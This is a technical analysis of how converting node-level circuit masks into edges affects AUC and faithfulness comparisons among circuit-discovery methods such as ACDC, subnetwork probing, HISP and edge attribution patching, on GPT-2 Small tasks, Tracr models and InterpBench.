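| Task | ACDC, edges | ACDC, nodes | SP, edges | SP, nodes | HISP, edges | HISP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.823 | 0.842 | 0.789 | 0.668 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.890 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.693 | 0.642 |
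| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.805 | 0.881 |

HISP scores higher over edges than over nodes on two of the three tasks, and SP does so on one, so conversion does not always lower the node-level methods' scores.

Edge and node AUCs measure success on different lists of items, however, so a rise or fall from one to the other is hard to interpret by itself. ACDC's lead over each node-level method is more informative:

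| Task | Lead over SP, edges | Lead over SP, nodes | Lead over HISP, edges | Lead over HISP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.080 | 0.212 |
| Greater-Than | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.160 | 0.248 |
| Docstring | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.177 | 0.069 |

Conmy and colleagues call the node-level results "broadly similar" to the edge-level ones. This description fits the ranking, since ACDC scores highest, SP second and HISP third on every task at both levels. It also fits SP, which trails ACDC by an average of 0.046 over edges and 0.041 over nodes. A change that small could easily be noise, and the published AUCs have no error bars. The description fits HISP poorly, because its gap to ACDC more than doubles on IOI and shrinks by more than half on Docstring.

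### Other objectives and ablations

The agreement in rank order does not survive a change of objective. Conmy and colleagues repeated the experiment with each task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI, in place of the KL divergence:

| Task | ACDC, edges | ACDC, nodes | SP, edges | SP, nodes | HISP, edges | HISP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.589 | 0.777 | 0.707 | 0.797 | 0.836 | 0.728 |
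| Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.766 | 0.812 | 0.811 | 0.706 | 0.631 |
| Docstring | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.941 | 0.821 | 0.889 |

On IOI, HISP ranks first at the edge level and last at the node level. On Greater-Than, ACDC ranks last at the edge level and second at the node level. SP has the highest node-level score on all three tasks, though it leads ACDC by only 0.003 on Docstring.

They also ran both objectives with zero ablation, for twelve comparisons in all on these tasks. Edge and node scores rank different methods first in five of the twelve, and they give the same full order in only four. Three of those four are the ones in the main comparison.

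One reason to give the main comparison more weight is that a circuit can score well on a task metric by doing the task better than the full model. On IOI, some circuits reached a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. Conmy and colleagues preferred the KL divergence for this reason. But they chose it as a better objective for finding circuits, and this doesn't make "broadly similar" true of the other settings.

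ACDC's AUC of 0.461 on Greater-Than also shows that an AUC may reveal little about the circuits people would actually use. With the same objective and a threshold of 0.01585, ACDC returned 68 edges, all of them in the 262-edge reference. That is a true-positive rate of 26% with no false positives, yet the whole curve scores below the 0.5 expected from random edges. Nine tenths of the plot lies beyond a false-positive rate of 10%, where a circuit has more than about 3,270 wrong edges, over twelve times the size of the reference. Pessimistic interpolation lowers the score further if a method has few points in that region. For example, a curve whose only useful point has true-positive and false-positive rates of 0.5 would have an area of 0.25.

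Conmy and colleagues report that IOI runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. The researchers did not expect circuits this large to matter much for circuit discovery, but most of the points on the frontiers of their curves came from these runs.

### Doubts about the HISP scores

HISP shows the largest differences between edge and node scoring in the main comparison, but its zero-ablation results are peculiar. Under zero ablation, HISP's formula uses a component's whole activation instead of the difference between its clean and corrupted activations, which should change the ranking of the nodes. Yet ten of HISP's twelve AUCs on these tasks are the same to three decimal places under both ablations, and the other two differ by 0.003. The most likely explanation is that both sets of results come from largely the same node scores.

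The other concerns the KL divergence. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that the divergence from the full model is zero when nothing is ablated. Zero is its minimum, so its gradient there is also zero. HISP's published formula takes the gradient at this point, so every node should score zero with the KL objective, but the reported AUCs are well above 0.5. Either the code departed from the formula, or the ranking came from small numerical errors multiplied by the differences in activation.

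The task-specific objective avoids the second problem, and under it HISP's scores still fall on IOI and Greater-Than and rise on Docstring. So the pattern doesn't depend on the KL results alone, although the exact HISP figures in the main comparison aren't very reliable.

### How projection changes ACDC's score

Node-level scoring also involves converting ACDC's output, from edges to nodes. A node counts as found if ACDC keeps even one of its edges, which can lower or raise ACDC's score.

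Scoring over nodes penalizes ACDC more for keeping a stray edge than scoring over edges does. Suppose that on IOI it keeps one edge between two heads outside the reference circuit. Over edges, this adds one false positive out of nearly 32,000 possible, which raises the false-positive rate by 0.003 percentage points. Over nodes, if each head counts as one node, it adds two out of 118, which raises the rate by 1.7 percentage points. The total is 118 because 118 of the model's 144 heads are outside the reference circuit and all twelve MLPs are inside it.

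Projection raises ACDC's score when ACDC finds the right nodes but few of their connections. The IOI reference has 26 heads and 12 MLPs, and all 38 nodes could be marked as found with just 38 well-placed edges, less than 4% of the edges in the reference. Wrong edges between correct nodes do not lower the projected score.

The results may show both effects. On Greater-Than, ACDC scores higher over nodes than over edges in all four settings, by 0.037 to 0.305. This is consistent with ACDC finding the right components but missing many of the connections between them. On Docstring, it scores lower over nodes in all four settings, by 0.032 to 0.104. The Docstring model has only 32 heads, and six are in the reference circuit, so one edge to a wrong head raises the node-level false-positive rate by almost four percentage points.

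Some of these heads counted as wrong may belong in the circuit. In one Docstring run, ACDC found head 1.0, which is not in the reference, but Heimersheim and Janiak had themselves later added it to improve performance.

### Reference circuits built from groups

Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit as a diagram of groups of attention heads, with arrows between the groups. To get a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next, through the query or through the key and value, as the diagram indicates. They also included all connections between MLPs and these heads, the inputs and the outputs. The resulting reference circuit has 1,041 edges.

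The breakdown below is reconstructed from this description and the original study's list of 26 heads. It gives the same total, which is some evidence that it is right. The last column counts the edges that the induced-subgraph rule would produce from a mask that kept exactly the right heads and MLPs.

| Kind of edge | In the reference | After converting a perfect node mask |
|---|---|---|
| From MLPs to heads | 567 | 567 |
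| From heads to MLPs | 123 | 123 |
| Among the embedding, MLPs and output | 91 | 91 |
| Between heads | 124 | 885 |
| From the embedding to heads | 45 | 78 |
| From heads to the output | 13 | 26 |
| Internal edges | 78 | 78 |
| Total | 1,041 | 1,848 |

Three quarters of the reference edges touch an MLP, and the converted mask gets all of these right because the reference includes every possible one. Almost all its errors are between heads, where only 124 of 885 edges count as correct. Overall, 56% of its edges are correct, and its false-positive rate is 2.5%. A method that returned this mask at one of its settings would have an AUC of at least 0.975. SP and HISP score far lower on IOI, at 0.823 and 0.789, so most of their shortfall must come from their choice of nodes or from gaps in their curves.

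Including all the MLP edges also makes 0.5 too low a baseline. A method that kept all twelve MLPs from the start and then added heads in random order would score about 0.66 over edges, and about the same over nodes if each head counts as one node. HISP's 0.668 over nodes is therefore no evidence that it can distinguish the right heads from the wrong ones.

A reference that connects every head in one group to every head in another can favour converted node sets over edge-level output. The reference here connects four heads that suppress the repeated name to the queries of 13 later heads that write names to the output, which gives 52 edges. If only ten of these edges matter to the model, an edge-level method that returned exactly those ten would miss 42 edges that the reference counts as correct. A node-level method that kept all 17 heads would get credit for all 52. Conversion would also give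 it 278 wrong edges among those heads, but they would raise its false-positive rate by less than one percentage point. The node-level method would therefore gain four percentage points in true-positive rate over the edge-level method, even though it describes the model less accurately.

Nobody has established how many of the group-to-group edges matter, but weak evidence suggests that many do not. Syed and colleagues estimated the effect of each edge in the IOI circuit and sorted the estimates by the group each edge comes from. For the previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads (the four heads that suppress the repeated name), the estimates centre on zero. Only the estimates for edges from the name-writing heads lean clearly in one direction. This evidence is weak because the estimates are approximate and a distribution centred on zero can still contain some large values.

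The Greater-Than reference involved a similar choice. Conmy and colleagues connected MLPs within a group to each other but did not connect heads within a group. The published circuit also contains all connections from earlier layers to the queries of certain middle-layer heads. These connections would have made up more than half of the reference, so Conmy and colleagues added only those from early MLPs. A different choice would have changed the AUCs for all three methods.

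Docstring is the exception, because its reference specifies individual connections between heads. If group-built references favour converted node sets, the node-level methods should lose more from edge scoring on Docstring than on the other two tasks. Relative to ACDC, they do. When scoring moves from nodes to edges, HISP's gap to ACDC widens by 0.108 on Docstring but narrows on IOI and Greater-Than. SP's gap widens by 0.023 on Docstring and 0.008 on IOI, and narrows by 0.016 on Greater-Than. However, three tasks are too few to separate the effect of the reference from their other differences, including the model. Projection also lowers ACDC's node score on Docstring, which would produce the same pattern.

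The Docstring reference may also be less reliable than its precision suggests. When Conmy and colleagues ablated everything outside its 37 edges, the mean logit difference was −1.6, so on average a wrong variable name had a higher logit than the correct one. The mean logit difference is 0.48 for the full model and −0.62 for the eight heads found by hand with all their connections. Those heads also have a lower KL divergence than the reference, 0.83 against 1.1. At least some connections that the reference leaves out therefore contribute to the task.

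The other two reference circuits do better but still fall short of the full model. The IOI reference has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. On Greater-Than, the probability difference (the total probability on valid end years minus that on invalid ones) is 72% for the reference and 84% for the model.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) a few months after ACDC. It scores edges on the task's own metric, with nearly the same formula that HISP uses for nodes, and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. It computes all the scores with two forward passes and one backward pass, so it is much faster than ACDC.

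"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" tested edge attribution patching (EAP) on the same three tasks, using edge-level ROC curves. EAP had the highest AUC on two tasks, and ACDC with the KL objective had the highest on the third. The paper concluded that EAP outperforms all previous methods, partly because it is much faster. It did not run SP or HISP, so its claim about those two methods depends on ACDC having beaten them in 2023.

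EAP should also have a higher edge AUC than SP and HISP on the two tasks where it beat ACDC, because ACDC with the KL objective had a higher edge AUC on every task than SP or HISP achieved with any objective or ablation. This indirect argument doesn't show how EAP compares with SP or HISP on the task where EAP lost to ACDC.

The paper and its appendices contain no node-level curves, so the argument can't be extended to nodes. A footnote states that attribution patching also works on nodes but was used only on edges. According to the statement of contributions, Conmy advised scoring edges instead of nodes, and Syed then found that this outperformed ACDC.

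The comparison did not include an experiment that ran EAP and HISP with the same prompts and metric. Because HISP, as adapted in 2023, is nearly the same as attribution patching on nodes, this would have shown fairly directly how much accuracy is lost by scoring nodes and converting the results to edges.

Another result in the paper makes it harder to treat edge AUC as a measure of which edges matter. On Docstring, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the measured effect of patching each edge and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). An approximation this loose can still agree well with a human-made list of edges, perhaps because the list itself only roughly reflects the edges' effects.

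### A sparse-autoencoder method

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) also uses the 2023 convention. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. O'Neill and Bui trained one on the outputs of attention heads, using only ten examples per task, and replaced each output with the index of its most active feature. A head belongs to the circuit if enough of these indices occur only on prompts where the model can do the task.

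They compared this method with ACDC, SP and HISP on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. For SP and HISP they followed Conmy and colleagues' setup, including the count of edges between unmasked nodes. They report that their method had higher AUCs than all three on every task, for both nodes and edges, except that ACDC had a higher AUC for edges on Docstring.

The edge-level half of this comparison is hard to accept because O'Neill and Bui's edge-level version still outputs a list of heads, with no edges. It starts from pairs of heads and looks for pairs of features that occur together only when the model can do the task. It then counts how often each head appears among the top half of the pairs and applies its threshold to the heads. To draw the circuits, O'Neill and Bui connected all heads in a layer to all heads in the next, which is another conversion rule.

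They defend the comparison by arguing that their method and ACDC both end in a yes-or-no decision about each head. This is true of ACDC after projection to nodes, but the edge AUCs from 2023 depend on a decision about each of about 32,900 edges in GPT-2 Small. A list of heads also contains no MLPs, so scoring it against the 1,041-edge IOI reference would require a further rule. If the published edge-level bars show AUCs over heads next to AUCs over edges, the bars measure different things.

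O'Neill and Bui also averaged each competitor's AUC over the KL and task-specific objectives. With the 2023 figures for resample ablation, averaging alone moves ACDC from first place to last in edge AUC on IOI, with ACDC at 0.73, SP at 0.77 and HISP at 0.81.

The node-level comparison is more convincing, since all the methods' results can be expressed as nodes. However, O'Neill and Bui came close to the 2023 results with a much cruder score: the size of the difference between each head's average outputs on the two kinds of prompt. With about 500 examples, this score reached an AUC of roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and Greater-Than. SP's node AUCs on those tasks were 0.842 and 0.827, though its nodes also included MLPs.

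### An objection on a forum

Readers also noticed the mismatch between edges and nodes. In the forum post *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) learned masks over sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 9B model. The masks gave more faithful circuits than a gradient-based ranking of the same features. One commenter found this surprising because the technique looked the same as SP, which had done about as well as ACDC in 2023, and ACDC had done somewhat worse than attribution patching.

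The commenter suggested that SP and ACDC had not been compared on equal terms, because ACDC pruned edges while SP pruned nodes and kept all edges between them. The commenter added that SP would have done better than attribution patching if Syed and colleagues had compared the two on nodes. The commenter also objected that EAP's advantage had been measured only against hand-found circuits, with no test of faithfulness.

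The 2023 scores partly support this. Because HISP is close to attribution patching on nodes, the scores already include nearly the comparison that the commenter wanted. With resample ablation, SP beats HISP over nodes on all three tasks and both objectives, by 0.047 to 0.185. With zero ablation, HISP scores higher in every case, but those are the HISP scores that appear to be copies.

In the comparison over nodes, whether ACDC or SP scores higher depends on the objective. ACDC still leads with the KL divergence, while SP leads with the task-specific metrics, though only narrowly on Docstring. The mismatch between node-level and edge-level circuits therefore can't explain all of ACDC's lead in the main comparison, but that lead also doesn't show that ACDC is better in general.

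Caples and colleagues replied that the papers on ACDC and EAP had measured overlap with a manual circuit, while their own post measured faithfulness and completeness (how much the full model's performance drops when the circuit is removed). They thought that the use of sparse-autoencoder features quite possibly explained most of the difference in results. They did not address the point about edges and nodes, and their experiments could not have settled it, because both methods they compared select nodes.

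## Scores on models whose true circuit is known

The language-task scores depend on reference circuits that people drew by hand, and an edge missing from them may still matter in the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing an algorithm first and then building a transformer that runs it. On these models, even when a method selects exactly the right components, the conversion to edges can lower its edge score considerably. The models are tiny, though, so the loss looks larger than it would be on a language model.

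### Tracr and the two test models

Tracr is a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023. It turns a program written in RASP into transformer weights that run the program exactly, so no training is needed. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to things that attention heads and MLPs can do.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, SP and HISP on two Tracr models, X-Proportion and Reverse. X-Proportion reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. The model has two layers, each with one head and one MLP, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. Reverse has three layers and outputs a list in reverse order. The reference circuits have 10 edges for X-Proportion and 15 for Reverse. Neither model outputs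 a probability distribution, so instead of the KL divergence, the methods minimised the distance between the model's output and the correct answer.

The clearest results come from the runs with zero ablation:

| Model | ACDC, edges | ACDC, nodes | SP, edges | SP, nodes | HISP, edges | HISP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.909 |
| Reverse | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.801 | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.750 |

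SP's perfect node scores mean that it found exactly the reference nodes of each model for at least one value of $\lambda$. Its edge scores are still 0.171 below perfect on X-Proportion and 0.199 below on Reverse.

### How a perfect node mask loses edge AUC

X-Proportion is small enough that we can see where the loss comes from. If we treat each component as one node and draw a single edge between each pair, without separating queries, keys and values, the model has six nodes (the input, two heads, two MLPs and the output) and 15 edges.

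The program needs four of these edges. MLP 0 reads the input and marks each "x". Head 1.0 reads these marks from MLP 0 and position information from the input, and sends the proportion to the output. The table shows what the induced-subgraph rule does with each mask that keeps only necessary components.

| Kept besides input and output | Edges after conversion | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
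| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MLP 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Head 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MLP 0 and head 1.0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The perfect mask adds two false edges, from the input to the output and from MLP 0 to the output. Only 11 edges lie outside the reference, so these two give a false-positive rate of 18%. If the method returns nothing useful at smaller sizes, its AUC is 9/11, or 0.818. If it also returns head 1.0 alone at some setting, the AUC rises to 0.864, the highest value possible with node masks.

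SP's published score of 0.829 lies between these two values. This is partly luck, because Conmy and colleagues scored a finer graph with ten reference edges, which would have different limits. But the calculation shows that conversion alone can cause a loss of about this size.

As in the docstring example, about half of the loss in the worse case comes from adding the edges as one block, and the rest comes from the two false edges.

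### Other possible causes

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly under the same conditions, so a bad reference or an unsuitable ablation can't explain SP's lower edge scores. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC recovered them at any threshold above zero. This is plausible because most weights in a compiled model are exactly zero, and cutting an unused edge changes nothing.

SP's node AUC of 1.000 also makes it unlikely that SP chose the wrong components. However, the paper doesn't specify whether the node score treats a head's query, key and value as separate nodes. If the score counts whole heads, SP could have kept an unnecessary query and still received a perfect score. That query would add false edges that a better node mask would have avoided.

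The number of masks SP trained could matter too, because a missing intermediate mask lowers the edge AUC but does not affect a node AUC that is already perfect. As on the language tasks, the scores have no error bars.

The corrupted-prompt results are a warning against attributing every drop from node to edge scores to conversion:

| Model | ACDC, edges | ACDC, nodes | SP, edges | SP, nodes | HISP, edges | HISP, nodes |
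|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | 0.679 | 0.750 | 0.525 | 0.818 | 0.679 | 0.909 |
| Reverse | 0.200 | 0.312 | 0.193 | 0.375 | 0.577 | 0.750 |

ACDC outputs edges directly, yet its edge scores are lower than its node scores by 0.071 and 0.112. SP's edge scores are lower by 0.293 and 0.182. On Reverse, the second figure in each pair, ACDC's drop is more than half as large as SP's even without conversion.

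HISP's scores are the same in both tables, to three decimal places. Its language-task scores show the same pattern, so the zero-ablation figures are probably not a separate measurement. HISP also has the highest edge AUC on Reverse in the second table, although ACDC is the best method there according to the paper's main text.

### A disputed edge in X-Proportion

All three methods do much worse in the second table than ACDC does in the first. Miller and colleagues traced this to the reference circuit. Head 1.0 takes only position information from the input, and this information is the same in every prompt. Resample ablation, which substitutes values from another prompt, leaves it intact, so cutting the edge from the input to head 1.0 does no harm. Zero ablation deletes it, and the model fails. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

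Miller and colleagues concluded that a set of prompts does not by itself determine the best circuit. A researcher must also decide whether working out positions is part of the task, and does so implicitly by choosing an ablation method. The 2023 reference circuits contain the edges that zero ablation requires, but the main 2023 experiments used corrupted prompts.

One detail in the 2023 paper does not fit this explanation. Conmy and colleagues write that they randomised the corrupted inputs' positional embeddings because they could not otherwise recover components that depend only on position. The disputed edge would then carry different information in the two runs, and resample ablation should show that the head needs it. If the published curves come from runs with this adjustment, the low scores must have some other cause as well.

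### Edge-native SP and HISP

Miller and colleagues changed both the methods and the reference. In their versions, SP learns one mask value per edge, and HISP scores each edge by approximating the effect of patching it. With these versions and the references suited to resample ablation, ACDC, SP and HISP all recovered both circuits perfectly.

This result required the new reference, not just the edge-native versions. Miller and colleagues also drew curves against the older references, and there the methods did not fully recover the circuits. This was true of ACDC too, which had always worked on edges.

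For X-Proportion at least, no choice of nodes can give a converted node mask an AUC of 1. Both conversion rules always keep the input and the output, so every converted circuit contains the direct edge between them. The program does not use that edge, so it is always a false positive.

The new reference makes X-Proportion harder for converted masks. Without the disputed edge, the circuit is a chain from the input through MLP 0 and head 1.0 to the output. The disputed edge is a shortcut past MLP 0, and a mask that keeps the right nodes has to include it. In the six-node graph, the perfect mask has three correct edges and three false ones. An edge-native method can still reach an AUC of 1, but the highest possible AUC for a converted mask falls from 0.864 to 0.778 under the induced-subgraph rule and is 0.556 under the outgoing-edge rule.

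In Appendix E of the same paper, Miller and colleagues isolate the effect of granularity by comparing node and edge versions of ACDC, SP and HISP on the resample-ablation reference, with the same type of ablation throughout. They wrote a node version of ACDC for this comparison. Including ACDC helps because its two versions use the same search procedure, so a difference between them is harder to attribute to how a mask was trained or a gradient estimated.

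They present the results as ROC curves. The accompanying text doesn't include AUCs, state which versions did better, or explain how the node versions' outputs were converted to edges. The limits above apply under either of the usual conversion rules, so the node versions could not have matched a perfect edge-native result on X-Proportion. This argument doesn't show how far short they fell.

### InterpBench: trained models with a prescribed circuit

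Two compiled models are a small sample, and they don't closely resemble trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a larger set of test models. These are new transformers trained to carry out the same computations as Tracr models, but with more ordinary weights.

Their training method, Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), matches each component of the Tracr model with a component of the new one. It then combines three objectives:

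1. Replace a component's activation with its value on another input, in both models. The new model's output should match the Tracr model's.
2. Replace the activation of an unmatched component in the new model. Its output should not change.
3. Run the new model normally. Its output should be correct.

The second objective extends an earlier method. Without it, components outside the intended circuit can contribute to the task. The new models have up to four heads per layer, so they have spare heads that a circuit discovery method should reject.

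The benchmark has 86 models, but the paper compares methods on only 16 of them. One of the 16 computes the same proportion of x's as X-Proportion. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, node-wise SP, edge-wise SP, EAP, and EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a variant that averages gradients over several points for a better approximation. All scores are AUCs over edges. For node-wise SP, they used the induced-subgraph rule, which they describe as a simplification.

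They also merged each head's query, key and value inputs before scoring, in the reference and in every method's output, because SIIT does not control what happens inside a head. Merging makes the comparison easier for node-wise SP. On the docstring task, many of the false edges added by conversion ran from a correct source to the wrong input of a correct head. After merging, such an edge counts as correct if the source feeds any of the head's three inputs in the reference.

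Each effect size below is the probability that the first method has a higher AUC than the second when one model is drawn at random for each method, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference between the methods.

| Comparison | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC against node-wise SP | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| ACDC against edge-wise SP | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| Edge-wise SP against node-wise SP | 0.645 | 0.016 |
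| Edge-wise SP against EAP-IG | 0.486 | 0.31 |

ACDC performs much better than node-wise SP on this benchmark but barely better than edge-wise SP, so most of the apparent difference between the two algorithms disappears when both work on edges. This is stronger evidence than the Tracr scores because it comes from 16 models and from two versions of one method.

The published p-values fit a paired test, although Gupta and colleagues attribute them to an unpaired one. With 16 models per method, an effect size of 0.541 would give a p-value of about 0.7 in an unpaired test. One of the published values, 0.000031, is the smallest that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give for 16 pairs. A paired test is a sensible choice because all the methods ran on the same models, and it can detect a small difference that recurs from model to model.

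The paper makes ten such comparisons without stating a correction for multiple comparisons. With the simplest correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten, ACDC's lead over node-wise SP remains significant, but its lead over edge-wise SP and the difference between the two versions of SP do not. So edge-wise SP likely outperforms node-wise SP, but this is not firmly established.

Gupta and colleagues suggest another reason for SP's weakness. They found very small gradients in the SIIT models, and SP depends on gradients while ACDC does not. Small gradients may explain why plain EAP did badly, but they are a less convincing explanation for SP, because edge-wise SP also learns by gradient descent and came close to ACDC. Conversion seems to explain most of the gap better, although the two versions of SP also train different numbers of mask values and may settle on different nodes.

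### Many of the circuits are very simple

The benchmark probably understates how much conversion would lower scores on a more complicated circuit. For eight of the 16 models, the smallest, median and largest effects of the circuit's nodes are identical in Gupta and colleagues' mean-ablation results, probably because each of these circuits contains a single head or MLP.

Conversion can introduce little error when the circuit has only one component between input and output. If the input is one node, a perfect mask gives the edge into the component, the edge out of it, and one false edge directly from input to output. The chain with a shortcut, which node rankings in general can't get right, requires at least two components between input and output, or a shortcut that the mask can't exclude.

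*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar lack of variety across the whole of InterpBench. It excluded 48 of the benchmark's models as duplicates because, once queries, keys and values were merged, they had the same circuits as eight others. InterpBench therefore provides fewer independent tests than it has models.

Tan and colleagues added eight models, built with the same training procedure from another collection of RASP programs. They trained a graph neural network on models with known circuits to predict which edges belong to a circuit in other models. On 16 held-out models (15 from InterpBench and one new), it reached a median edge AUC of 0.946. A second method, adapted from a tool for explaining graph neural networks, reached 0.950.

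They reran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and both node-wise and edge-wise SP on the same 16 models and plotted all the results together. Their main text calls the new methods competitive with these baselines as a group but does not discuss the difference between the two versions of SP. The study shows that researchers still used both versions in 2026, but they state no conclusion about how conversion affects the scores.

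Tan and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the effect of cutting one edge can depend on whether another edge into the same component is intact, because the component responds nonlinearly to the sum of its inputs. Separate scores for each edge can't represent this dependence, so an edge-native method that scores edges independently may still misrepresent the circuit, even though it avoids conversion errors.

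### What carries over to trained language models

The loss can be much larger on Tracr models than on GPT-2 Small. In the six-node version of X-Proportion, two false edges lower the score by up to 0.18 because only 11 edges lie outside the circuit. GPT-2 Small has nearly 32,000 edges outside the IOI reference circuit, and a perfect node mask would lose at most 0.025. InterpBench is closer to Tracr in this respect. The largest graph among Tan and colleagues' held-out models has 1,520 edges, and many have far fewer.

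The mechanism follows from the structure of the graph, so it applies whether a compiler or ordinary training produced the weights. How much it matters depends on how densely a real circuit connects its components.

SIIT models resemble ordinarily trained models more closely than Tracr models do. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on all three kinds of model and measured accuracy after removing what ACDC had left out of the circuit. Across thresholds, the accuracy of the SIIT models correlated at 0.80 with that of the ordinarily trained models, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr models. Both correlations are averages over five tasks, and the ordinarily trained models were just as small.

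Circuit nodes are much easier to distinguish from other nodes in these models than in GPT-2 Small. In 11 of the 16 SIIT models, resample ablation of any circuit node changed the output every time, while no node outside the circuit changed it more than 9% of the time. Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement for IOI on GPT-2 Small, leaving out the first MLP. Ablation changed the output in 2.8% of cases on average for circuit nodes and 0.9% for other nodes. Some nodes outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. A node-level method is therefore more likely to choose the wrong nodes in GPT-2 Small, and those mistakes would be mixed with the losses from conversion.

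Even a built-in circuit depends on the kind of ablation used. The SIIT models were trained so that resample ablation outside their circuits would not change their output, and mean ablation of single nodes gives nearly the same results. Zero ablation gives different results, and in one of the 16 models, zeroing a typical node outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. SIIT also enforces the reference edges only indirectly, because it trains the models by replacing node activations.

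Each of these models also performs only a single algorithm, whereas a language model performs many overlapping tasks. None of the models has the layer normalisation found in GPT-2. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes a wider concern among researchers that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not represent larger models, but they argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on the most advanced language models. EAP's results cast doubt on this. It did worst on InterpBench, where edge-wise SP beat it on all 16 models, yet it had the highest edge AUC on two of the three language tasks when Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC. Either the hand-made references inflated EAP's scores on the language tasks, or the very small gradients in SIIT models put it at a disadvantage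 it doesn't have on GPT-2 Small.

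## Faithfulness compared at equal circuit size

ROC scores need a reference circuit, and for language models the available ones are human guesses of uneven quality. Researchers can do without a reference by measuring how faithfully each method's circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour. They run each method at several settings, plot each circuit's faithfulness against its number of edges, and compare the methods at equal size. A circuit lies on the *Pareto frontier* of such a plot if no other circuit is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

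Converting a circuit's node mask into edges changes how its size is measured but not its faithfulness because, as shown earlier, ablating nodes gives the same output as ablating the corresponding edges. The edge count includes every connection between kept nodes, whether or not the model uses it for the task.

### What conversion adds to the edge count

Conmy and colleagues made this comparison on a model small enough to count by hand, with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. If a mask keeps $a$ heads in the first layer and $b$ in the second, the induced-subgraph rule gives

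$$1 + 7(a+b) + 3ab$$

edges. The 1 is the edge from the embedding to the output. Each head adds three edges from the embedding, three internal edges and one edge to the output, and each pair of heads in different layers adds three more. With all sixteen heads the formula gives 305, the full graph's total.

The task is *induction*, which means continuing a repeated sequence. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model should predict "ley", because "ley" followed "Durs" earlier. In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. An induction head in the second layer uses this information to find what followed the current token last time and copies it. At one threshold, ACDC found a previous-token head and two induction heads.

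On the standard account, these three heads need only 16 edges:

- The previous-token head reads the embedding through its value and writes to the keys of both induction heads (three edges).
- Each induction head reads the embedding through its query and its value, and writes to the output (six edges).
- Seven internal edges link the queries, keys and values in use to their heads' outputs.

The previous-token head's query and key need no edges because they depend on position, which resample ablation leaves intact. A node mask that keeps the same three heads converts to 28 edges. If the standard account is complete, the two circuits are about equally faithful, but the converted one has 75% more edges. They would be the same size in a plot against the number of heads.

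Each additional head adds more edges as the mask grows. Once a mask contains four first-layer heads, every second-layer head adds 19 edges. An edge-level method can include the same head with three edges: one into its value, one inside the head and one to the output.

The difference is larger in GPT-2 Small. Suppose a mask keeps the 26 heads and 12 MLPs of the IOI reference circuit, plus one unnecessary head in layer 6. By the same counting, the extra head adds 106 edges, about a tenth as many as the reference circuit has, but increases the number of nodes by less than 3%.

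Conmy and colleagues count edges because a faithful circuit with few edges is less likely to contain components that take no part in the behaviour. This justifies penalising unnecessary components, but comparing circuits by edge count also ranks a node mask below an edge circuit that contains the same components, which their reason doesn't justify.

### The induction experiment

Conmy and colleagues used 40 sequences of 300 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Every sequence contained a pair of adjacent tokens that recurred later. They measured each circuit's KL divergence from the full model only where the model had to complete a repeated pair, and tested the circuits on held-out text. They ran ACDC, SP and HISP with both zero and resample ablation, and counted the edges of SP and HISP circuits by the induced-subgraph rule.

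The plots show circuits of up to 120 edges. For masks on whole heads, this range covers roughly the first half of the model, since four heads in each layer give 105 edges and five give 146.

Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC performed better than SP and HISP with both kinds of ablation. They also report that every point on the frontier with at least 20 edges in the zero-ablation plot came from an ACDC run, which they call "a slight advantage".

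Conversion might explain an advantage that starts at about this size. A mask on whole heads exceeds 20 edges if it keeps more than two heads. Keeping the previous-token head and both induction heads takes 28 edges, or 24 if the mask also drops the previous-token head's unneeded query and key. From that size on, a node mask that contains the whole mechanism also contains eight to twelve edges that ACDC could leave out. ACDC may also have chosen better components, and a plot against edges alone can't separate the two explanations. A second plot against the number of heads would have helped.

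Because this plot uses zero ablation, conversion could also have changed the KL divergence, as explained earlier for masks on queries, keys and values.

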